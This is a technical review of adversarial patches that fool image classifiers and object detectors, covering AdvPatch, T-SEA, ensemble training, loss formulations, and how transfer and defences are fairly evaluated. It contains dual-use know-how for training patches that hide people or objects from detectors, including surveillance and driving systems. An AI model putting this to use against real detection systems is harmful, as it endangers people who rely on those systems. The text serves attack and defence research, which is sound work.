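# Ensemble, meta-learning and augmentation methods for transferable adversarial patches

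## Universal patches and why they fail on unseen models

An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted pattern that makes an image classifier or an object detector fail. Most earlier attacks changed the pixels of one picture by amounts too small for a person to notice, whereas a patch visibly replaces one region and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration in *Adversarial Patch*, using a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table. The image classifier VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker was a universal patch, a single pattern trained to work on many images.

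Training a patch requires gradients, which measure how a model's output changes when each pixel of the patch changes slightly. The model used to compute them is called the surrogate. White-box strength is how well the patch works on its surrogates, and transfer is how well it works on held-out models, which are used only for testing. VGG16 was one of the five surrogates used to train the toaster sticker, so the photograph shows white-box strength but doesn't show whether the sticker transfers. The two can differ greatly, particularly for object detectors.

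### What classifiers and detectors output

An image classifier returns one score per class for the whole image. Brown and colleagues argue that this format makes it vulnerable to patches. A photograph may contain several items, but only one label counts as correct, so training rewards the network for picking out the most salient one. A patch can exploit this by being more salient than any real object.

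An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. To produce this list, it scores a large, fixed set of candidate boxes, called anchors or priors. YOLOv2, an early member of the YOLO family, divides the image into cells of 32 × 32 pixels and considers five candidates per cell, so a 416 × 416 image has 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates. For each candidate, the network outputs a position, a width and height, a score for every class, and an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the box contains any object.

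YOLOv2 does all this in a single pass, so it is a one-stage detector. *Faster R-CNN* (2015), the standard two-stage design, first uses a proposal network to score nine candidate boxes at each of roughly 2,400 positions, over 21,000 in all. A second network then classifies only the candidates with high objectness scores.

Many candidate boxes land on the same person, so most detectors finish with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the most confident box, discards the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats with what remains. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

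NMS is also why a detector is harder to fool than a classifier. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) points out that hundreds or thousands of candidates may overlap one object. If an attack suppresses only the highest-scoring candidate, NMS keeps the next one. To hide a person, the patch has to suppress every overlapping candidate at once, across different positions, sizes and shapes. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) met the same difficulty in *ShapeShifter* when they made Faster R-CNN misread stop signs.

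Current detectors have changed some of these parts. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two output heads. The default head returns at most 300 boxes without NMS, while the dense head scores 8,400 candidates and still needs it. Like most other recent models, YOLO26 has no separate objectness score. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, trained patches against such models by minimising the highest class score instead. For YOLOv10, which also has two heads, they added up the highest score from each.

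### The training problem and AdvPatch

Write *f* for the surrogate, *x* for an image, *p* for the patch and *A*(*x*, *p*) for the operation that pastes the patch into the image. Let *L* be a loss that is low when the model fails as the attacker intends. Training a universal patch on *N* images then means solving

$$\min_p \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(A(x_i,p))\big)$$

Averaging over images makes the patch universal, because a pattern that works against only one background improves the average only slightly. Brown and colleagues also average over random positions, sizes and angles, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). The optimization changes only the patch's pixels and keeps the surrogate's weights fixed.

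Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, applied this scheme to person detection with YOLOv2 as the surrogate. Later papers call their method AdvPatch and use it as the standard baseline. Its loss has three terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

The confidence term, *L*<sub>obj</sub>, is the highest objectness score in the image. The smoothness term, *L*<sub>tv</sub>, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels of the patch, which penalises noisy patterns. The printability term, *L*<sub>nps</sub>, sums the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest printable colour. Thys and colleagues set the weights α and β by trial and error.

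Each training step starts with a batch of pedestrian photographs and the boxes YOLOv2 has drawn around the people in them, so no one has to label the images by hand. The program takes the current patch, which began as random values, makes small random changes to its angle, size, brightness, contrast and noise, and pastes it at a fixed place relative to each box. YOLOv2 processes the altered images, and the program computes the three loss terms. It then backpropagates the total loss through the frozen network and the pasting operation to the patch, and the optimiser adjusts the patch's pixels. Because the confidence term is the maximum score in each image, its gradient comes only from the top-scoring box, until that box's score drops below another's. Wu and colleagues instead sum a penalty over every candidate box whose score is still above a cut-off.

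Thys and colleagues took the people YOLOv2 detected in the test images without a patch and measured how many it still detected with one. It detected 87.14% of them with a patch of random noise and 26.46% with the trained patch. Covering part of the body therefore accounts for about 13 points of the loss, and the trained pattern for about 60 more.

They also tried minimising the score for the class "person" instead of objectness, but that patch left 77.58% of detections in place, hardly better than noise. Minimising the class score tended to make the detector choose another class. One patch, from a run that combined the two scores, came to look like a teddy bear, one of the classes YOLOv2 had learned. They note that such a patch transfers less well to a model trained on data without teddy bears.

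### Average precision and attack success rate

Detector papers mostly report average precision (AP), and *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes the usual procedure. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a real object is above a threshold, commonly 0.5, and no box with higher confidence has already been matched to that object. The evaluator ranks all boxes by confidence and, at each rank, computes precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

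In a hypothetical test set with four people, the detector returns five boxes on the clean images and three when each person has a patch.

| Images | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| Clean | 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| Clean | 0.80 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| Clean | 0.70 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Clean | 0.60 | yes | 4/5 | 4/4 |
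| Patched | 0.85 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| Patched | 0.80 | no | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Patched | 0.45 | yes | 2/3 | 2/4 |

Before measuring the area, the evaluator fills dips in the curve by raising each precision to the highest value at the same or higher recall. For the clean images, that gives a precision of 1 over the first half of the recall range and 0.8 over the second, so AP = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. With the patch, precision is 1 over the first quarter, 2/3 over the second and zero after that because two people have no box, so AP drops to 0.42. Papers usually write these as 90 and 42, and a lower score under attack means a stronger patch.

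Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, so the two are equal when a test covers only people. mAP@50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains, while mAP@50:95 averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

Attack success rate is easier to read. It is the share of cases in which the model fails as the attacker intended, but it depends on what counts as a detection. In the example, if we ignore boxes with a confidence below 0.5, the patch hides three people out of four, a success rate of 75%. With a cut-off of 0.4, the same patch and boxes give a rate of 50%.

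Published cut-offs for a successful attack vary widely. *DisPatch* (2025), which deals with patches that make detectors report nonexistent objects, counts a success when a false box has a confidence over 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1 with the patch. The overlap threshold can matter even more. In the *AdvSerial* benchmark (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a plain white patch has a success rate of 16.95% against YOLOv2 when a detection must reach an IoU of 0.5. At an IoU of 0.9, its success rate is 98.86%, because hardly any box fits that tightly.

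### How AdvPatch fares on other detectors

Thys and colleagues reported that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, but gave no figures. In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) later measured AdvPatch on eight detectors, training it on each in turn and testing it on the other seven. They used each detector's output on clean images as the ground truth, so every detector starts from an mAP of 100.

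The patch trained on YOLOv2 cut that detector's mAP to 5.66. On the seven held-out detectors, mAP averaged 36.46 with the trained patch and about 75 with a plain grey one. The trained patch therefore transferred, roughly halving mAP relative to the grey patch, but its effect was far weaker than in the white-box setting.

Other surrogates did worse. YOLOv3-tiny, a cut-down model, gave the strongest white-box result, an mAP of 1.39, but the weakest transfer, with a held-out average of 61.83 against about 73 for a grey patch. Faster R-CNN gave the best transfer, with a held-out average of 26.75, though its white-box score was 8.62. White-box strength is evidently a poor guide to how well a patch works on unseen models.

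Other experiments found a larger loss. The patches in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), which hid cars from YOLOv2, did not transfer to two-stage detectors and succeeded in only 10.5% to 13.8% of cases on YOLOv3. In the *AdvSerial* benchmark, which renders patterned clothing on pedestrians, Huang and colleagues report that the 2019 AdvPatch, made with a single surrogate, had a success rate of 52.57% on YOLOv2 and 25.71% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 5.52% for white clothing on Faster R-CNN. Small versions of the newer YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 still detected between 92% and 97% of the people wearing AdvPatch.

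The direction of transfer is less settled. Wu and colleagues, who trained on 10,000 images with their own loss, found that YOLO patches transferred well to Faster R-CNN models, while Faster R-CNN patches had little effect on YOLO models. This nearly reverses the *T-SEA* ranking, in which Faster R-CNN was the best surrogate. The two papers used different training images, losses and image resolutions, and neither isolates which of these is responsible.

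### The surrogate as training data

The usual explanation for the gap is overfitting. A model that has fitted its training images too closely has picked up accidents of those images, and does worse on new ones. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) carried the idea over to attacks: finding an adversarial example resembles training a model, with the attacked models in the role of the training data. For patches, Huang and colleagues spell this out in *T-SEA*. In ordinary training the images are given and the model's weights are the unknowns. In patch training the pixels are the unknowns, and the images and the surrogate are both given. With *K* surrogates, training minimises

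$$\hat R(p)=\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_k(A(x_i,p))\big)$$

whereas transfer depends on the expected loss over all the models the patch might meet, *R*(*p*). Learning theory bounds the gap between two such quantities by a term that shrinks roughly as √(log *c* / *n*), where *n* is the number of training examples and *c* measures how flexible the thing in training is. AdvPatch has hundreds of images, so it generalises to new photographs fairly well. It has one surrogate. As far as models are concerned it learns from a sample of size one, and nothing in the loss separates a weakness that detectors share from a quirk of YOLOv2.

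Two results from Wu and colleagues suggest what the patch overfits to. They printed their YOLOv2 patch on posters and photographed it upright and upside down. The inverted patch did poorly, which points to it exploiting specialised behaviour the detector has learned rather than a general weakness to busy patterns. They also retrained YOLOv2 from scratch. The patch worked at least as well on the retrained copy, reducing AP to 7.5, compared with 10.7 on the original. So the quirks it exploits come more from the architecture and training data, which the two copies share, than from one particular set of weights.

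That second result also shows where the analogy is weak. Learning theory normally assumes independent draws from a population, and a retrained YOLOv2 is hardly a new draw. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) address this problem for attacks on classifiers. They argue that surrogates are usually trained on similar tasks, so a sound analysis cannot treat them as independent. Their bound on the loss of transfer tightens as the number of surrogates grows and loosens as the surrogates become more dependent. The bound applies to small changes to single images, so it supports the reasoning for patches but doesn't prove it.

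Independent surrogate detectors are hard to find. Six of the eight detectors in *T-SEA* are YOLO models, and of the 28 that Bayer and colleagues tested, only the RT-DETR family is not YOLO. Most public detectors were also trained on the same dataset, COCO. There is also no defined population of "all detectors" to sample from, since future architectures may resemble none of today's. Ten surrogates can therefore provide much less information than ten independent examples, and a good average result on related held-out detectors is weak evidence that a patch will work on a different kind.

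Still, most of the remedies come from the analogy with model training. Ensemble attacks train one patch against several surrogates, which is like collecting more data, and they differ in which surrogates they use and how they weight them. Related methods look for a patch close to the optimum of every surrogate, on the assumption that it will also be close to the optimum of an unseen model. Random transformations, such as EOT and input diversity (randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient step), correspond to data augmentation. Self-ensemble methods such as T-SEA use one surrogate and randomly vary the model, its images or the patch instead of adding surrogates. Meta-learning treats each surrogate or group of images as a separate task and trains a patch, or a starting point for one, to work on a new task immediately or after a few steps of adaptation.

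## Setting up a fair test of transfer

To measure how much a training technique adds to transfer, an experimenter trains one patch with it and one without it, then compares the two on held-out models. The result depends on the held-out models, the single surrogate used as the baseline, the control patches, the patch size, the compute given to each method, the number of repeat runs, and the models included in the average. Published tests differ on most of these choices, and two of the tests rank AdvPatch and T-SEA in opposite orders.

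### Which models to hold out, and which baseline to beat

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for image-classifier attacks that train against several surrogates and then query the target to refine the result. It concludes that earlier evaluations were systematically biased because they ignored how the choice of surrogates affects transfer and left out targets hardened against attack. Its benchmark has 17 settings, with similar or mixed surrogates and ordinary or hardened targets. Existing methods failed to carry over to the harder settings, and the queries brought little or no benefit. These attacks make small changes across a whole image, so the results don't apply directly to patches, but tests of patches can be biased in the same way.

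Models can be similar in several ways, although the usual advice is to hold out models from different families. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated these sources of similarity by training 60 classifiers to tell real faces from manipulated ones. They used every combination of six backbones (the main feature-extracting network), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They attacked 2,000 images on each classifier and tested the results on all the others, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs per attack. With AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, a shared backbone raised the success rate by 22 percentage points and shared pretraining by 9. With an attack that uses EOT, shared pretraining added 21 points, shared training data 19 and a shared backbone 13. A shared broad family, convolutional or transformer, added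 only 4 to 7 points.

This study also concerns faint perturbations of whole images, and it trained each classifier only once. If patches behave similarly, switching to a new architecture removes only part of the resemblance between surrogate and target. For example, all 28 detectors that Bayer and colleagues tested use official weights trained on COCO. Wu and colleagues also tested their COCO-trained patches on detectors trained on another dataset, Pascal VOC, and found those detectors easier to fool.

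Transfer depends on model size as well as family. Bayer and colleagues trained ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tested all 280 on every detector. Larger models usually produced patches that transferred better than those from smaller models of the same family, and the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the best surrogates. Patches from YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred worst. Sufficiently large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were also among the hardest targets. A held-out set of mostly small networks can therefore make a method look better than it is. Because there are so many YOLO variants, it also makes sense to average results within each family before averaging across families.

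The baseline should be the best single surrogate. In the AdvPatch tests by Huang and colleagues, switching the surrogate from YOLOv3-tiny to Faster R-CNN lowered held-out mAP by 35 points. The two averages cover slightly different sets of seven detectors, but the difference is still larger than the gain Huang and colleagues report for T-SEA with any surrogate. An ensemble could therefore beat a YOLOv3-tiny patch just by including Faster R-CNN. The comparison also depended on the surrogate in Wu and colleagues' tests, where the ensembles did better overall than the Faster R-CNN patches but worse than the YOLO ones. Ideally, the experimenter picks the best surrogate on separate validation models, since picking it on the test models gives the baseline an unfair advantage.

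The baseline also needs tuning. With YOLOv2 as surrogate, Huang and colleagues lowered AdvPatch's held-out mAP from 36.46 to 16.59 by changing only the learning-rate schedule and the patch size during training. The full T-SEA method reached 9.16. Tuning therefore accounts for about 20 points of T-SEA's 27-point improvement over the original AdvPatch, and the self-ensemble accounts for about 7.

### Control patches and patch area

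A patch with any pattern hides part of the object. The table below gives some of the AP scores that Wu and colleagues measured for people in COCO images. R50-C4 and R50-FPN are two versions of Faster R-CNN, and the "painting" is a crop of a Seurat that resembles their YOLOv2 patch.

| Patch | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Random noise | 53.0 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 70.0 |
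| Grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Painting | 47.9 | 51.6 | 43.4 | 62.6 |
| Trained on R50-C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Trained on R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |

A grey patch cuts R50-C4's AP from 78.7 to 45.9. The patch trained on R50-C4 lowers it by another 21 points, so covering the person does more damage than the trained pattern, even in the white-box setting. On YOLOv3, the trained patch lowers AP by 24 points, but grey accounts for 16 of them, so the full drop overstates how well the pattern transfers.

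Controls can also show that a patch judged weak did transfer. Wu and colleagues judged Faster R-CNN patches weak against YOLO models, but with one of them, the R50-FPN patch, YOLOv2 scored about 25 points lower than with a grey control patch.

In a test on other object classes, a patch trained to hide horses reduced AP on horses from 84.5 to 27.9, but a grey patch reduced it further, to 22.7.

One control isn't enough, because detectors react differently to different plain patches. Grey did more damage than random noise on all four detectors in the table, while the painting did more damage than grey only on the two YOLO models. Bayer and colleagues found that all their detectors were sensitive to mid-grey. They suspect this is a side effect of training, since developers often pad images with that shade. A careful test reports several controls and compares the trained patch with the most damaging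 one. An upside-down copy of the trained patch, which Wu and colleagues used in their poster experiment, is an even stricter control because it keeps the colours and textures.

Patch area has to be equal too. Area grows with the square of the side, so a patch whose side is 0.2 of the box's length covers 78% more than one at 0.15. Huang and colleagues kept the area the same for every method they compared, though T-SEA trains at a smaller size than AdvPatch. Extra coverage can strengthen an attack without any improvement in the training method. When Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) raised the number of T-SEA patches from one to three in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Faster R-CNN's AP dropped from 43.67 to 36.52.

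### Compute, repeated runs and averages

An ensemble attack with four surrogates needs four passes for every batch of images. If the single-surrogate baseline trains for the same number of steps, it gets a quarter of the compute, and some of the ensemble's gain may come from the extra compute. Training length also varies widely. On the same INRIA training images, Bayer and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (full runs through the images) and Huang and colleagues for up to 1,000. TransferBench similarly equalizes effort among attacks that query their target by giving each the same query budget.

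Repeated runs are rarer. Two runs of the same method produce different patches because the starting pixels and the transformations are random. Bayer and colleagues allow for this with ten patches per detector, but the main comparisons of AdvPatch and T-SEA give a single score per setting, with no measure of spread.

Results from the detectors that Wu and colleagues retrained suggest how large the spread could be. YOLOv2's AP was 22.6 with the patch from the original R50-FPN and 17.6 with the patch from the retrained R50-FPN. Retraining the target made a bigger difference. With the original R50-FPN patch, a retrained YOLOv2 had an AP of only 12.9, although the two copies of YOLOv2 scored almost the same on clean images (63.6 and 62.7). A gap of five or even ten points between two methods on a single detector could therefore come from the particular weights. Repeats should vary the patch's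 random seed and, where resources allow, the model weights.

Averages should leave out the surrogates. Otherwise they mix white-box strength with transfer, and an ensemble's average includes more white-box scores than a single-surrogate method's does. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes surrogates in its averages. Its ensemble attack, AdvAD, uses YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, and the reported average covers those two detectors and SSD. On COCO, the average is 28.32 for AdvAD and 32.09 for AdvPatch, which has only YOLOv5 as a surrogate (lower scores mean stronger attacks). On SSD, the one detector that neither method trained on, the score is 32.08 with AdvAD, 37.47 with AdvPatch and 52.07 with a white patch. AdvAD's lead is larger on SSD than in the average, but a lead on one detector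 is weak evidence of general transfer.

Even a properly held-out average can mislead, because it hides which pairs of models an attack transfers well between. In the deepfake study, the mean success rate over all other surrogates was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the EOT attack. When Mamede and colleagues took, for each image, the best result from any surrogate that had a different backbone from the target and lacked the target's full training data, the success rate rose to 64.48%. That is an upper bound, since a real attacker would need feedback to know which version worked, and a universal patch has to stay the same across images. For patches, the practical remedy is to publish the result for every pair of surrogate and target. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, for example, the held-out average for AdvPatch trained on YOLOv2 covers scores from 18.07 on YOLOv3-tiny to 48.49 on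 YOLOv4.

### Why two tests rank AdvPatch and T-SEA differently

Huang and colleagues report a held-out mAP of 19.59 for T-SEA and 48.25 for AdvPatch on the INRIA person images, with YOLOv5 as the surrogate. In Zhu and colleagues' COCO results, T-SEA is slightly weaker than AdvPatch, with an average of 34.23 against 32.09. Those averages include the surrogate, so the table below recalculates them over SSD and Faster R-CNN only.

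| Test | AdvPatch | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: INRIA, people, seven held-out detectors | 48.25 | 19.59 |
| Huang and colleagues: COCO, people, held-out detectors | 52.54 | 38.87 |
| Zhu and colleagues: COCO, all classes, two held-out detectors | 35.52 | 37.24 |
| Zhu and colleagues: Pascal VOC, all classes, two held-out detectors | 27.46 | 29.85 |
| Zheng and colleagues: INRIA and COCO, people, white-box | 33.89 | 36.57 |

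Leaving out the surrogate doesn't change the order. The choice of detectors doesn't explain the order either, since T-SEA was far ahead on the same two in the INRIA test, with 17.14 against 47.71 on Faster R-CNN and 30.78 against 50.73 on SSD. The images explain part of it, because T-SEA's lead shrank from 29 points to 14 when Huang and colleagues moved their patches from INRIA to COCO.

Huang and colleagues score only people, the class their patches were trained to hide, whereas Zhu and colleagues average over all classes, at an IoU threshold of 0.45. The patches may also differ, if Zhu and colleagues trained their own copies with their own settings.

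Huang and colleagues use each detector's own clean predictions as the ground truth. This makes detectors of different quality easier to compare, but it also treats their mistakes as correct. Suppose a detector finds eight of ten people in a set of clean images and draws two false boxes. A patch then removes four of the real detections and both false ones. Recall against human labels falls by half, from 8/10 to 4/10. If the clean predictions are the ground truth, it falls from 10/10 to 4/10, because removing the two false boxes counts as part of the patch's effect. Zhu and colleagues don't state their ground truth or list clean scores, so readers can't work out how much each patch lowered mAP.

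It is also unclear which method produced the 48.25. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the original AdvPatch in their main comparison, but in their breakdown of T-SEA's components they list the same pair of scores for the tuned baseline. The difference matters because the two methods are 20 points apart when YOLOv2 is the surrogate.

Zheng and colleagues' white-box comparison also puts AdvPatch narrowly ahead, though it doesn't test transfer. The evidence for T-SEA's large advantage in transfer so far comes from its developers' experiments. The one outside test of transfer in the table didn't reproduce that advantage, but it differs from the developers' experiments in too many ways to refute their result.

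### Transformer detectors and hardened targets

All eight detectors in the T-SEA tests are convolutional networks, and so are the three in the AdvAD tests. Transformer detectors, which use attention to relate distant parts of an image, need separate tests because their white-box results are a poor guide to how well they resist patches trained on other detector families. Among the 11 detectors that Zheng and colleagues tested, the transformer DDETR had the lowest AP under white-box attack, 4.56. It scores 92.23 on clean images, according to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Yet Bayer and colleagues found that another transformer, RT-DETR, was relatively resistant to patches trained on YOLOv7 and YOLOv8.

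Targets may also have defences. Zheng and colleagues ran a unified evaluation of 11 of them against 94 patches from 13 attack methods. Most of these defences try to locate the patch and blank it out before the detector processes the image. Without a defence, patches meant to hide people reduced average AP to 30.74. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76, compared with 92.70 on clean images.

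The choice of defence also changes the ranking of attacks. T-SEA was stronger than AdvPatch with NutNet as the defence (68.03 against 72.32, where lower scores mean stronger attacks) but weaker with NAPGuard (79.21 against 74.36).

These patches were trained to fool the detector without the defence in place, whereas an adaptive attack takes the defence into account during training. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past many of the defences, although PAD, which needs about 30 seconds per image, remained fairly effective. A patch may fail against a defended detector because it was trained without the defence.

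Adversarial training hardens the detector by including attacked images in its training data. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to patches. At each step, it places a square at a random spot inside an object's box, divides the square into 64 tiles and keeps the 32 with the largest gradients. It fills those tiles with an adversarial pattern, adds a faint perturbation over the whole image, and updates the detector on the result. The table gives AP on the INRIA images when AdvPatch trains directly against each detector.

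| Detector | Ordinary training | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 | 77.6 |
| FCOS (one-stage) | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| DN-DETR (transformer) | 2.4 | 56.3 |

Faster R-CNN's clean AP fell only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4. Under adaptive attack, its AP ranged from 19.3 to 64.4 across ten defences that don't rely on adversarial training.

In the appendix to *PBCAT*, a T-SEA patch trained on the ordinary Faster R-CNN barely transferred to the hardened detector. AP was 31.7 on the ordinary model and 90.9 on the hardened one. When the patches came from another hardened detector, AP was between 59.9 and 83.1, so hardened surrogates restored some of the attack's strength. *PBCAT* does not test YOLO models because no adversarially pretrained backbones were available for them.

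The best surrogates for an ordinary target may therefore be the wrong ones for a hardened target. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports this reversal for image classifiers, again with perturbations rather than patches. Against an ordinary ResNet50, attacks using ordinary surrogates had a success rate 35 percentage points higher than those using hardened ones. Against hardened targets, hardened surrogates did better by 6 points on average. For one attack on a hardened Swin-L model, the success rate was 8.16% with hardened surrogates and 0.53% with ordinary ones. Averaging results across both kinds of target would hide the reversal, so a test should report them separately.

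## Training one patch against the average of several models

The most direct way to stop a patch overfitting to one surrogate is to train it against several. At each step, the program runs the patched images through every surrogate, combines the results into a single loss and adjusts the patch to reduce it. Published methods differ in what they combine, and the choice affects which surrogate influences the patch most.

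### Averaging losses, logits or probabilities

Suppose a patch should make *K* classifiers choose a target class. Classifier *k* produces a list of raw scores *z*<sub>k</sub>, called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is ℓ(*z*<sub>k</sub>) = −log *q*<sub>k</sub>, where *q*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the target class. The three common ways to combine the classifiers are:

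$$L_{\text{loss}}=\frac1K\sum_k \ell(z_k),\qquad L_{\text{logit}}=\ell\Big(\frac1K\sum_k z_k\Big),\qquad L_{\text{prob}}=-\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_k q_k\Big)$$

With only two classes, everything depends on the margin *m*<sub>k</sub>, the target's logit minus the other one. The patch fools classifier *k* when its margin is above zero. Differentiating with respect to the patch gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{loss}}=-\frac1K\sum_k(1-q_k)\nabla m_k,\qquad \nabla L_{\text{logit}}=-\frac{1-\bar q}{K}\sum_k\nabla m_k,\qquad \nabla L_{\text{prob}}=-\frac{\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)\nabla m_k}{\sum_k q_k}$$

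where *q̄* is the probability that corresponds to the mean margin. Take a patch that already fools surrogate A comfortably but doesn't yet fool surrogate B.

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 4 | −2 |
| Probability of the target class | 0.982 | 0.119 |
| Weight in the gradient, averaging losses | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Weight in the gradient, averaging logits | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Weight in the gradient, averaging probabilities | 0.016 | 0.095 |

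Suppose that brightening one pixel by one unit raises A's margin by 3 and lowers B's by 1. When the program averages losses, the gradient for that pixel is −0.009 × 3 + 0.440 × 1 = 0.41, so it darkens the pixel, which helps against B. When it averages logits, the gradient is −0.134 × 3 + 0.134 × 1 = −0.27, so it brightens the pixel and makes B harder to fool. The mean margin is 1, so the merged classifier already chooses the target class even though B does not.

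Averaging losses therefore gives most of the weight to surrogates that the patch does not yet fool. This is usually the purpose of an ensemble, but a surrogate that no patch can fool will keep receiving weight. Averaging probabilities has the opposite weakness. If B's margin were −6, its weight would be only 0.0025, compared with 0.018 for A, and B would have little effect on training.

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) averages the logits of four classifiers with equal weights, and its best attack succeeds 82% of the time on average against eight defended models. All the attacks it compares combine the four classifiers in the same way, so the results don't show whether averaging logits works better than averaging losses.

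Attacks on detectors can rarely average logits, because the candidate boxes of different detectors don't correspond. Instead, these attacks add up the detectors' losses, or reduce each detector's output to a single confidence score and average the scores.

### Where ensemble attacks began

The idea goes back to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), who reasoned in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. Using 100 images and five ImageNet classifiers, they held out each classifier in turn and averaged the probabilities of the other four with equal weights. They made faint changes to whole photographs, one at a time, so their results don't cover patches or universal patterns.

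The table compares their ensembles with the best single surrogate for each held-out model. For targeted attacks, it shows the percentage of cases in which the model chooses the attacker's intended wrong class, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack. For untargeted attacks, where any wrong class counts as success, it shows the model's remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

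| Held-out model | Targeted success, best single | Targeted success, four surrogates | Remaining accuracy, best single | Remaining accuracy, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% | 19% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 13% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% | 17% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 19% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 5% | 5% |

The targeted gains are very large. The ensemble images were more distorted, at about 31 on a scale of 255 compared with about 23 for the single-surrogate images, but when Liu and colleagues raised the single-surrogate images to the same distortion, targeted success on other models still didn't exceed 5%. In the untargeted test, the ensemble images were less distorted, at about 17, and did better on four models, but on GoogLeNet they only matched the attack that used VGG-16 alone.

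Targeted success was highest on the three ResNets, each tested with the other two among the surrogates. It was lowest on GoogLeNet, the only model of its type.

The ensemble images were somewhat weaker in the white-box setting. Targeted images made with one surrogate fooled that surrogate every time, while those made with an ensemble fooled the surrogates they were made with in 63% to 99% of cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the loss is based on fooling the merged model, without requiring the image to fool each member.

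They also computed a separate Adam update for each of the four surrogates and then added the updates together. Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so a surrogate with unusually large gradients could not dominate. Most later patch methods add the losses before computing an update, which removes this safeguard.

### Ensemble patches for classifiers

Brown and colleagues applied the idea to universal patches. They used five ImageNet classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) and maximised the average log-probability of "toaster". They compared four cases:

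- a patch trained on all five models and tested on the same five
- a patch trained and tested on one model
- a patch trained on four models and tested on the fifth
- a photograph of a real toaster, as the control

For each patch size, Brown and colleagues pasted the patch at random places in 400 test images. They reported the success rates as curves rather than in a table. The rates rise with patch size, and at 10% of the image size the white-box patches succeed very often, while the toaster photograph does poorly. A printed patch also transferred to an outside classifier, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

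This experiment shows that an ensemble patch can transfer, but not how much the ensemble contributed. The single-model patch was tested only on its own surrogate, so its transfer can't be compared with that of the four-model patch. VGG16 and VGG19 also have similar architectures, and holding out one leaves the other in training.

In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) tested the approach on many more models. They trained ten patches, each for a different target class such as "banana" or "electric guitar", against AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. Each patch covered 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, about 5% of its area. They summed the three surrogates' losses and trained for 5,000 epochs on only 20 images, with random rotations and shifts. They then pasted each patch into 5,000 test images and published the results as a benchmark.

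They report detailed scores for 15 models. The table averages these scores within each group of three.

| Group | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with patch | Chose the target class | Target class among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 61.3% | 16.5% | 43.2% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary training | 71.0% | 47.4% | 7.1% | 24.2% |
| Adversarial training | 60.0% | 45.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Extra data augmentation | 67.3% | 43.9% | 5.0% | 16.4% |
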